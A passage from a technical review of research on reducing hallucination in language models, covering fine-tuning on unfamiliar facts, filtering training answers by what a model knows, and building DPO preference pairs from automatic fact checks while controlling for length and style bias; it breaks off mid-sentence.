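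Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether answers were right. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model answers unfamiliar questions. They hypothesised that it learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that minimises the loss across all unfamiliar training examples, like the 50-30-20 split above. They trained Llama 2 7B several times, changing only the target answers. In one multiple-choice run, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split, while on familiar ones it still favoured the right letter.

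In an experiment with trivia questions, replacing the targets of unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" made the model abstain more often as the test questions became less familiar. A control run used just as many "I don't know" targets but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and that model abstained at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. To teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, the "I don't know" targets therefore have to be on questions that this particular model can't answer.

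Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to discourage guessing, but Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the reward. Their models guessed when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and abstained when it wasn't penalized. Reward models also guess when they rate unfamiliar answers. If all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct. Kang and colleagues found that such overestimates do more harm than underestimates, and they made long answers more factual by training reward models to avoid overestimating.

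### Why little-known facts do damage

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning a model on facts it stored only weakly in pretraining can reduce its factual accuracy. They divided question sets into a better-known and a lesser-known half, using the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page or, for history questions from MMLU, the model's loss. They then fine-tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each half. Training on the better-known half raised accuracy over the lesser-known half by 7 percentage points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions, and matched training on the full dataset. Training on a random half worked almost as well, which suggests that including a reasonable number of well-known facts prevents most of the loss in accuracy.

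Their explanation is that a model has two ways to answer a question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" It can use what it has stored about Wallock, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation, such as actor. Ghosal and colleagues call the second way a shortcut, and they analyse it in a transformer with a single layer. They define the salience of a fact as

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

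where $s$ is the subject (Wallock), $r$ the relation (occupation) and $a$ the correct answer. The function $\phi$ turns each of these into a vector, and the matrix $W_V$ stores the associations between them. Salience measures how strongly the name alone points to the right answer. The model's attention determines how much weight the name gets compared with the words that state the relation. If the weight on the name falls to $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant, the model answers wrongly. With $d$ at 0.6, a fact with a salience of 3 survives until the weight falls to 0.2, but a fact with a salience of 1 is already lost at 0.6.

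Each training step moves attention towards the part of the question that better predicts the target. When the model has stored little about the subject, that part is the relation. Every question about an occupation uses the same relation words, so the shift also affects questions about other people. The model loses access to the facts, though they can remain in $W_V$ throughout.

In a controlled experiment that supports this account, Ghosal and colleagues used only questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor" to make two training sets, one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones. They tested on questions with other answers, where the shortcut would fail. The model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent for the model trained on obscure ones, and its attention to the subject's name was stronger. The two models did about equally well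 on the most popular test subjects, but a gap appeared as less popular ones were included, so training on famous subjects helped most with obscure questions.

Joshi and colleagues (2023), whose work Ghosal and colleagues discuss, propose a rival account in which truthful training data leads a model to adopt a credible persona. If so, it should be enough for the examples to be true. But both training sets in the controlled experiment were true and had the same answers, so the persona account can't explain the gap between their results. It could partly explain why training on either set gave a much higher score than the 20.1 per cent the model got with prompting alone, but learning the question format could also explain that.

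More recent work suggests that new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the errors to "factual forgetting", in which new facts disturb the model's existing representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If a shortcut causes the errors, later training might restore access to the old facts, but if interference has damaged those facts, the model may have to learn them again.

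### Rewriting the training answers

The experiments so far mostly used short questions about single facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used ordinary instruction data, in which an answer makes 18.5 claims on average and the model may know most of them. They compared two ways of keeping the training answers within the model's knowledge. In the generation approach, the base model writes the answers itself, as in the earlier method FLAME. In the estimation approach, developers keep the original answer but remove the claims that the model doesn't seem to know. The earlier method UNIT-cut removes claims to which the model gives a low probability.

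Evidence Rewrite, one of the two new methods, adds a fact check to the generation of training answers. A classifier picks out the prompts that call for factual knowledge, and the other prompts keep their original answers. For each factual prompt, the base model drafts an answer and expands it. GPT-4o-mini splits the result into claims, checks each against passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too little supported content remains, the training answer is a refusal.

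Recall Rewrite starts from the original answer and uses no outside evidence:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that should bring the claim out.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
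5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produced an answer that implies it and no more than two produced one that contradicts it.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal.

One original answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. All ten times, Qwen 3 4B instead gave 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined, so the rewrite left out the 85 per cent figure. Overall, the method removed 21 per cent of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 of about 3,500 answers into refusals.

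Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data. They then asked it about 500 varied real-world entities (the WildHalu test) and had it write biographies of 500 people. The table's precision figures cover only the answers the model gave.

| Training answers | WildHalu: precision | True claims | Refusals | Biographies: precision | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
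| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest precision, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. Its true claims in biographies fell by about half, while its false claims fell further, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. The biography score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, partly because Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported. The biographies the model actually wrote averaged only about 52. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the standard model had invented things. UNIT-cut's gains were smaller, but it lost almost no true claims.

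The effect on refusals also appeared in UnknownBench, a test that mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented concepts. On one of its three parts, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 51 to 79 per cent. But the reported precision implies that the refusal rate on answerable questions also rose, from 24 to about 47 per cent. Overall accuracy on that part rose by less than three points.

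Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training targets while keeping the number of refusals fixed. When every knowledge-dependent claim was known, biography precision was 51.8 per cent and the model refused 214 times. With half of them known, precision was 39.5 per cent with 13 refusals, and with none known it was 39.1 per cent with 4. The difference therefore comes from the training answers that were not refusals. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to abstain only if its training answers match what it knows. The result is the strongest evidence in the study, though it covers one model and one dataset, and the targets with fewer known claims were somewhat shorter.

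The results for OLMo 3 7B were similar. Recall Rewrite raised precision from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent on WildHalu, higher than the official OLMo versions that had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning. On biographies it reached 47.3 per cent, below the 51.8 of the final official version. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from Recall Rewrite would survive those later training stages.

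### Estimating what a model knows

A developer who wants to filter training answers has to estimate the model's knowledge first, and the more direct estimates cost more.

| Estimate | Work before training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | Look up page statistics | Ignores differences between models |
| Probability of the target | Run the model once over each answer | Depends on wording |
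| Repeated sampling | 12 answers per question for Kang and colleagues, 170 for Gekhman and colleagues | Needs short answers that a program can check |
| Questions about each claim | 10 answers per claim, plus a second model to write questions and judge answers | Faulty questions remove known facts |

Recall Rewrite cost Becker and colleagues $43.98 in fees for the second model, or about 1.3 cents per training example. At that rate, a million examples would cost around $12,700, and the base model would also have to produce more than 100 million short answers. The method's estimates of what the base model knows are still imperfect. About a fifth of the claims it removed had no contradicting answer, because the questions had failed to get a clear reply.

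Early stopping takes less effort, and it avoided most of the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. It may not be enough for longer answers, since Becker and colleagues trained for only five passes over the data and still found a large effect.

Leaving out unknown facts means the model doesn't learn them, but Becker and colleagues think retrieval or further pretraining is a better way to supply them. Filtering too strictly causes a more avoidable loss, because keeping only the facts a model always gets right would discard the Maybe Known ones, which gave Gekhman and colleagues their best results.

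## Building preference pairs from automatic fact checks

Human fact-checking is too slow and expensive to supply preference training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per model-written biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Researchers therefore use programs to score several answers to the same prompt, and build preference pairs for DPO from those scores instead of a human rater's choices.

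### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft. The model samples four answers, with enough randomness to make them differ. A second model splits each answer into atomic claims, and a checker compares every claim with Wollstonecraft's Wikipedia article. The counts here are invented:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
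| A | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| C | 25 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| D | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Four answers make six possible pairs. If the program compares them by precision, B beats the other three, and A and D both beat C. A and D tie, so the program discards that pair and keeps five. C loses every comparison even though it contains the most true claims. If the program uses F1@20 instead, A comes first and B comes last. The choice of score can therefore determine whether the model learns to write less or more.

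Each label also applies to a whole answer rather than to individual claims. When B beats C, DPO trains the model to favour all of B, including its two false claims, over all of C, including its sixteen true ones. Over thousands of pairs, the false claims should mostly be in the rejected answers, but the two answers in a pair also differ in length and style, and the model can learn those differences instead.

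### FactTune

This procedure, known as FactTune, comes from Tian and colleagues. For biographies, they took 463 well-known people, using 288 for training, 125 for testing and the rest for validation. For medical questions, they took 295 common conditions, using 150 for training and 100 for testing. The model wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about each condition. Pairing every answer with every other answer to the same prompt gives at most 12,960 training pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medical questions, before ties are removed.

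One version of FactTune uses FActScore as the rater, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, comparing them with Wikipedia. The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the claim's score is one of

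$$\text{maximum confidence} = \max_i p_i, \qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model says 14 times that Ma was born in 1955 and six times that he was born in 1953, the claim about his birth year scores 0.7 by the share of the most common year, or 0.58 by the sum of the squared shares. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

The results for Llama 2 7B, with claims counted per answer, were:

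| Model | Biographies: true | False | Precision | Medical: true | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| FactTune, maximum confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 | 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat + FactTune, Wikipedia | 20.0 | 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 | 6.2 | 66.7% |
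| Llama-2-Chat + FactTune, maximum confidence | 19.1 | 5.0 | 79.5% | 12.6 | 7.2 | 62.7% |

Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own chat version of the model, already trained on human preferences. According to the published abstract, FactTune's error rate was 53 per cent lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50 per cent lower on medical questions, though the precision figures in the results imply 47 and 50 per cent. But this compares a model trained for exactly these two tasks with a general assistant. Applying FactTune to Llama-2-Chat itself is a fairer test of what the method adds. Doing so reduced the share of false claims by about a fifth on biographies and about an eighth on medical questions.

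The gains can't come from new facts about the people in the test, because the training data contained no biographies of them and the model itself wrote every training answer. The version trained with Wikipedia checks made more true claims than the supervised model as well as fewer false ones, so it didn't improve just by saying less. It may have become better at recalling what it already knew, at choosing what to mention, or at satisfying the checker. To test the last possibility, Tian and colleagues paid people to check 25 answers from each of two Llama 1 models. The human-rated accuracy of biographies rose from 58 to 85 per cent after training, and that of medical answers from 66 to 84 per cent. The human checkers used the same Wikipedia articles as the program, so they could catch its misreadings but not gaps in Wikipedia.

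Training could worsen style. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia version more fluent than the supervised model in only 33 of 100 comparisons, but judged the maximum-confidence version more fluent in 75. The Wikipedia version also still made factual errors, such as crediting Greta Gerwig in a sample biography with an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not appear in.

Neither formula in the consistency version includes the answer that the biography gave. A biography that dates Ma's birth to 1953 and one that dates it to 1955 lead to the same question, and so to the same score apart from sampling noise. The score can therefore favour biographies that discuss things the model answers consistently, but it can't favour the right date over the wrong one. The biography results look like what such a score would produce. With maximum confidence, false claims fell from 6.5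 to 3.5, but true claims also fell, from 13.5 to 11.7. The pattern was stronger in Llama 1, where true claims fell from 13.5 to 9.7 and false ones from 6.5 to 2.4.

### Asking the model to judge its own claims

A model that sometimes gives a wrong answer may still judge it false when asked. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) use this idea to build preference pairs in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*. They also split answers into claims and turn the claims into questions, but then show the model each question with a proposed answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. The claim's score is the probability the model gives to "true". For each prompt, they average the claim scores within each full answer, mark the top-scoring answers as chosen and the others as rejected, and train with DPO. Unlike FactTune's consistency score, this score can differ between two proposed answers to the same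 question, such as 1953 and 1955.

The model was an overconfident judge without further training, so Zhang and colleagues tuned it on about 50,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia and 32,500 multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. For each question, the model sampled several answers, a separate program compared them with the correct answer, and training taught the model to call the matching ones true and the others false. The judge has learned from tens of thousands of checked answers, so the common description of the method as relying only on a model's internal knowledge is accurate only for the prompts it aligns on.

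Tuning the judge produced most of the gain. On biographies, Llama 2 7B's precision was 40.5 per cent before alignment, 42.7 with the untuned judge and 46.5 with the tuned one. Zhang and colleagues' rerun of FactTune's consistency version also reached 42.7, but they used far fewer training prompts than Tian and colleagues, which may have lowered its score. The model aligned with the tuned judge wrote longer biographies, so true claims per biography rose from 8.8 to 12.1, but false claims also rose, from 12.7 to 14.4, despite the higher precision.

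### When a model is consistently wrong

All these methods treat a model's confidence as a sign of truth, so they can reward confident errors. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 20 samples, but gives the correct year of Australia's federation, 1901, in only 12. By maximum confidence, a claim about the capital scores 1.0 and a claim about the year scores 0.6, so an answer that calls Sydney the capital scores higher than one that correctly dates the federation. An answer that named Canberra would also score 1.0, because it leads to the same question, but this model almost never writes one. Training would mostly teach the model to state more often that Sydney is the capital.

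Self-consistency can reward a false answer if the model gives it consistently. How often this happens depends on how many of the model's errors are consistent, which Tian and colleagues didn't measure. Their method works on average because consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. In one variant of their method, they grouped a model's sampled answers by meaning, then marked the largest group as chosen and the rest as rejected. They tried it on TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions. The table sorts Llama 2 7B's answers using the published percentages. Uninformative answers avoid the question and count as true on this test.

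| Training signal | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 11.4% | 49.6% |
| Largest group of agreeing answers | 42.3% | 2.1% | 55.6% |
| Model's own judgment, untuned | 41.1% | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Model's own judgment, tuned | 53.4% | 1.7% | 44.9% |

Rewarding agreement made the model answer questions it had previously avoided, and about two thirds of the extra answers were false. Llama 1 7B's false answers instead fell slightly, from 69.6 to 66.7 per cent, perhaps because it started with so many. Both models are small and old, so the result needs repeating on current ones.

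Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that has learned a misconception will probably also judge it true. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (AUROC), where guessing gives 50 per cent. Before tuning, the judge scored 80 per cent on commonsense questions but only 51 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tuning raised to 59. Even this weak judge improved the model's answers considerably, but most of its ability to spot misconceptions probably came from the known answers used to tune it.

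### Contrasting likelihoods

A newer signal asks the model for no answer or verdict at all. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how probable the model finds the wording of a claim after a description of factual statements, and again after a description of non-factual ones. The difference is the evidence for the claim:

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q(y \mid z_1) - \log q(y \mid z_0)$$

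Here $y$ is the claim, $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the claim's text, and $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the factual and non-factual descriptions. The method averages the log probabilities over the claim's tokens and repeats the comparison with five differently worded pairs of descriptions. Suppose the average log probability is −2.1 after the factual description and −2.4 after the non-factual one. The evidence is the difference, 0.3. If true and false claims are equally common, the logistic function converts this to a 57 per cent probability that the claim is true.

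Subtraction removes much of what has nothing to do with truth. A rare surname makes a sentence improbable under both descriptions, so its effect largely cancels. Srey and colleagues prove a version of this. If the errors in the two log probabilities have the same mean, the same standard deviation $d$ and correlation $\rho$, and the share of true claims is known, then the calibration error is at most

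$$\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $d$ at 1, the limit is 0.25 when the correlation is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

For building pairs, though, calibration matters less than ranking true claims above false ones, since a pair records only which score was higher. On 48,680 short statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the contrast had an average AUROC of 69 per cent, roughly the same as the best rival method, a normalised version of asking the model whether the claim is true. In English the contrast scored 78 per cent and the rival 74, but the contrast reached only 58 per cent in Hindi and 60 in Thai. Post-training also weakened the contrast, which averaged 74 per cent for base models and 65 for instruction-tuned models with their chat formatting, so a developer using it as a rater would do better to score claims with the base model.

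Srey and colleagues used this score to transfer knowledge between languages rather than to build preference pairs. They trained a model to assign a Hindi claim the same evidence that the original model assigned to its English translation. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the AUROC for Hindi statements from 57 to 71 per cent. The precision of 50 Hindi biographies rose from 27 to 33 per cent, and true claims per biography rose from 3.2 to 3.6. The Hindi claims had no labels, so the model seems to have gained better access to facts it already held in English. The test statements covered six ordinary topics, so it remains unclear how the contrast handles misconceptions. A falsehood that people usually state as fact might well get a higher probability after the factual description.

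### Factual pairs in general training

Factual training can interfere with an assistant's other tasks, such as writing stories, explaining recipes and following instructions. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine factual training with training for these tasks.

Lin and colleagues first experimented with biographies alone. Llama 2 7B wrote them with a precision of 39 per cent, or 55 per cent when it could consult retrieved Wikipedia passages. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen biography was written with retrieval and the rejected one without it. Precision fell to 23.5 per cent, with 35 false claims per biography. Using pairs made only from the model's own unaided biographies, ranked by FActScore, instead raised precision from 39 to 41.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to facts in the retrieved passages that the model probably didn't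 know, which would fit the experiments on unfamiliar facts. But the comparison doesn't isolate familiarity, because the two answers in each harmful pair always came from different sources, and any other consistent difference between the sources would also have separated chosen from rejected.

In the full method, for Llama 2 70B, the model first classifies each prompt by whether answering it requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. Of 3,200 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 1,013 were fact-seeking. For these, Lin and colleagues replaced each human-written answer with ten answers from the base model, which was given five similar prompts with human answers as examples. The other prompts kept their human answers.

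For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts, then grades from 1 to 5 how well each answer follows the instruction. A separate fact checker splits answers to fact-seeking prompts into claims and checks them against ten retrieved Wikipedia passages to score their factuality. For each type of score, the method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It drops a factual pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point on instruction-following, so that training for factuality doesn't also reward a less helpful answer. This left 18,603 instruction pairs and 4,211 factual pairs, and training drew equally on both kinds.

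The ablations show the trade-off. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a model trained with standard fine-tuning and instruction pairs. The other columns describe biographies.

| Fine-tuning answers | Preference pairs | Win rate | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human | Instruction | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
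| Human | Factual | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Human and self-generated | None | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human and self-generated | Instruction | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Human and self-generated | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Instruction pairs made the model more helpful, but also wordier and less accurate. Factual pairs alone made it more accurate and less wordy, and somewhat more helpful than fine-tuning only. Combining the two kept the helpfulness and recovered part of the accuracy. For biographies, changing the fine-tuning answers helped more than the factual pairs, which added only 1.6 points to precision in the full method. The factual pairs helped more with varied factual questions, adding 4.8 points on one set and 3.9 on another.

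Sorting the prompts mattered mainly for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues built factual pairs from all prompts, biography precision was slightly higher (46.8 against 45.0 per cent), but the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8 per cent. When they sorted the prompts and also tried to skip sentences that need no check, such as "Of course", precision fell to 42.9 per cent, probably because the sentence classifier made too many mistakes.

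None of these models matched the precision of the untuned base model, which reached 53.1 per cent on biographies when given five examples first, though it made far fewer claims (15.3 true and 13.5 false). FLAME is therefore better described as reducing the accuracy lost in alignment than as making the base model more factual. It is also uncertain whether FLAME preserves helpfulness, since Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain in factuality but not the win rate.

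### Labelling single sentences

In the Wollstonecraft example, answer B wins all its comparisons and its two false claims win along with it. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, address this by labelling sentences as well as whole answers. DPO is awkward for the purpose, because it would need two versions of a sentence that follow the same opening, and sampled answers soon diverge. They use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead, which needs only a label of chosen or rejected for each answer. Training increases the value

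$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is chosen} \\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected} \end{cases}$$

where $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ is the average drift of the model from its reference copy. A chosen answer has to gain more than this average, and a rejected one less.

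FactAlign applies this rule to both whole answers and single sentences. A whole answer counts as chosen if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. A sentence counts as chosen only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. For each sentence, the method treats the prompt and all earlier sentences as the context. The sentence-level loss gets twice the weight of the answer-level loss. After each of three rounds, the trained model writes new answers for the checker to label, so that the labels reflect the model's current mistakes.

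In a single round of training on Gemma 2B, leaving out the sentence labels lowered precision from 78.4 to 73.3 per cent. But the target of 100 supported claims strongly encouraged longer answers. Over the full three rounds, F1@100 rose from 62 to 87 per cent, while precision rose only from 77.4 to 79.6. The average answer grew from 67 claims to 135, so unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28. Llama 3 8B, which already wrote long answers, gained more precision, rising from 71.9 to 78.5 per cent, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29. Amatya and colleagues confirmed an improvement in the model that Huang and Chen released, but did not get one when they retrained it themselves.

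### Choosing a judge

The automatic judges differ in cost and in the errors they are likely to pass on. FactTune's 2,880 training biographies contain about 58,000 claims, or about 20 each. Having people check them all would take around 430 hours and cost roughly $11,400.

| Judge | Work for 58,000 claims | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | One lookup and one verdict per claim | Rejects true claims that the articles leave out |
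| Web search | One or more paid searches per claim, then a verdict | Accepts claims that unreliable pages repeat |
| Consistency | 1.2 million short answers | Favours whatever the model always says |
| Model's own verdict | 58,000 verdicts, after tuning on known answers | Accepts misconceptions the model shares |
| Contrasted likelihoods | 580,000 scoring passes, with no text to generate | Weak in some languages and after post-training |

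All of these methods also need a second model to split answers into claims, and the two based on questions need it to write the questions too.

Huang and Chen chose Wikipedia over Google Search to save money and to control what the checker could find. On the same answers, their checker's counts correlated with those of a Google-based checker at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for rejected claims. As they note, their labels record only what Wikipedia supports, so a model trained on them may learn to prefer well-documented facts to obscure ones. This distortion is serious for subjects that Wikipedia barely covers, though mild for biographies of famous people.

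An automatic checker can misjudge answers even when it has access to references. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their Wikipedia-based checker found, then by the number human annotators found. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, that means the checker puts two answers in the same order as people do about two-thirds of the time. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25. Pairing the best and worst of four answers should make the preference labels somewhat more reliable than this suggests, since the gap between them is wider.

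In FactTune, preference pairs built from Wikipedia checks gave about ten points higher precision on both tasks than pairs built from the model's own consistency. Part of that lead may come from the test, because FActScore was used both to build the Wikipedia pairs and to score the final models. A better reason to prefer outside evidence, where it exists, is that a checker's misreadings of an article are partly random, so the model learns little from them. A judge that relies on the model's own confidence makes its mistakes where the model is confidently wrong, and each round of training on those mistakes makes the model's errors harder to correct.

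## Keeping style and length from being learned in place of facts

Even when a fact checker labels every pair correctly, a model trained with DPO can learn the length or style of the true answers instead of their facts. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why.

### The first step of training

At the start of training, when every answer still has a score of 0, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

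where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, and at this point it gives every pair equal weight. Quirks that favour the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others average out. Anything that differs consistently remains, including length, tone and layout.

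Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze a simplified model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to $\frac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answers are 0.4 standard deviations more precise than the rejected ones and 0.6 standard deviations shorter. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights for precision and brevity change in the ratio 0.02 to 0.03, so the model at first learns brevity faster than precision.

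Later training steps don't generally undo this. In an approximation that holds while score differences stay small, the irrelevant feature still has some weight at the end of training. It can also gain weight when its average difference is zero, if it is correlated with the relevant features across pairs. More data from the same source doesn't help, because the averages stay the same.

Moya and colleagues tested a language model on choosing between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age only correlated with quality in the training data. A model trained with standard DPO picked the better hotel 92 per cent of the time on similar data, but only 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed. To correct this, they added ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, and labelled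 them at random. This raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87 per cent and left accuracy on the similar data unchanged.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that training on a tie changes nothing if the model already scores its two answers equally. They got similar benefits from fewer pairs by picking the ties with the largest score gaps instead of picking at random.

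### Matching answers by length

Length is the clearest example of a feature that a model can learn in place of facts, because an answer that leaves out false statements is usually shorter. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also sums a log ratio over every token, so an answer's length directly affects its score. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that pairs of answers with large differences in length affect training the most.

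Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, deal with this when they build the pairs. They sample ten answers to each prompt and take the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, provided that the gap exceeds 0.1 and the lengths satisfy

$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A chosen answer of 280 words can be paired with a rejected one of 300, but not with one of 400. The rule discards many pairs. If length went with the number of claims, none of the pairs from the four Wollstonecraft biographies would qualify. With ten answers per prompt, though, Chen and colleagues still got about 3,700 pairs from 4,000 prompts.

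Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering raised its average precision on six tests from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent but cut its true claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on the length-matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8 per cent and true claims to 25.7, so the model didn't improve by saying less. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 38 per cent of the time, down from 51 per cent before DPO. Matching length did not preserve other qualities that made the answers useful, such as relevance to the question.

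The bias can favour either short or long answers. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the chosen answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones for Phi-3 but longer for Llama 3. Replacing some of the rejected answers with others picked for their length increased the number of claims but lowered precision. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, found that penalising length in the training loss did worse than ordinary DPO on mathematics and coding, where a good answer may need to be long.

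### When the rejected answer is right

Matching the chosen and rejected answers for length leaves other differences in style. These are largest when the two answers have different authors, as when developers use a reference ("gold") answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This is a natural way to correct a model's mistakes, but the model's answer may be correct.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied this problem while teaching models the contents of new documents. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles and stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They then built 52,582 preference pairs from questions about the same texts, with gold answers from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also compared the model's answers with the source texts and judged about two thirds of the rejected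 ones factually correct.

One question is about how a character named Charlie responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The gold answer gives a 76-word explanation and ends with option C. The model's answer gives a similar explanation in 116 words, also picks C, and then writes out the option in full. Standard DPO lowers the probability of the model's answer because of its wording, even though it is correct. Across the dataset, the rejected answer was longer than the gold one in at least 98 per cent of pairs.

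The remedy starts from the margin $\Delta_i$, which measures how far training has moved pair $i$ towards its chosen answer, relative to the reference model. Yamamoto and Kawahara assume that it splits into a factual part and a style part:

$$\Delta_i \approx \Delta_i^{(F)} + \Delta^{(S)}$$

The style part has no index because they assume it is the same in every pair. If the rejected answer is false, they train on the pair as usual. If it is right, the pair differs only in style, so they invert it, treating the model's answer as chosen, and multiply its loss by a weight $w$:

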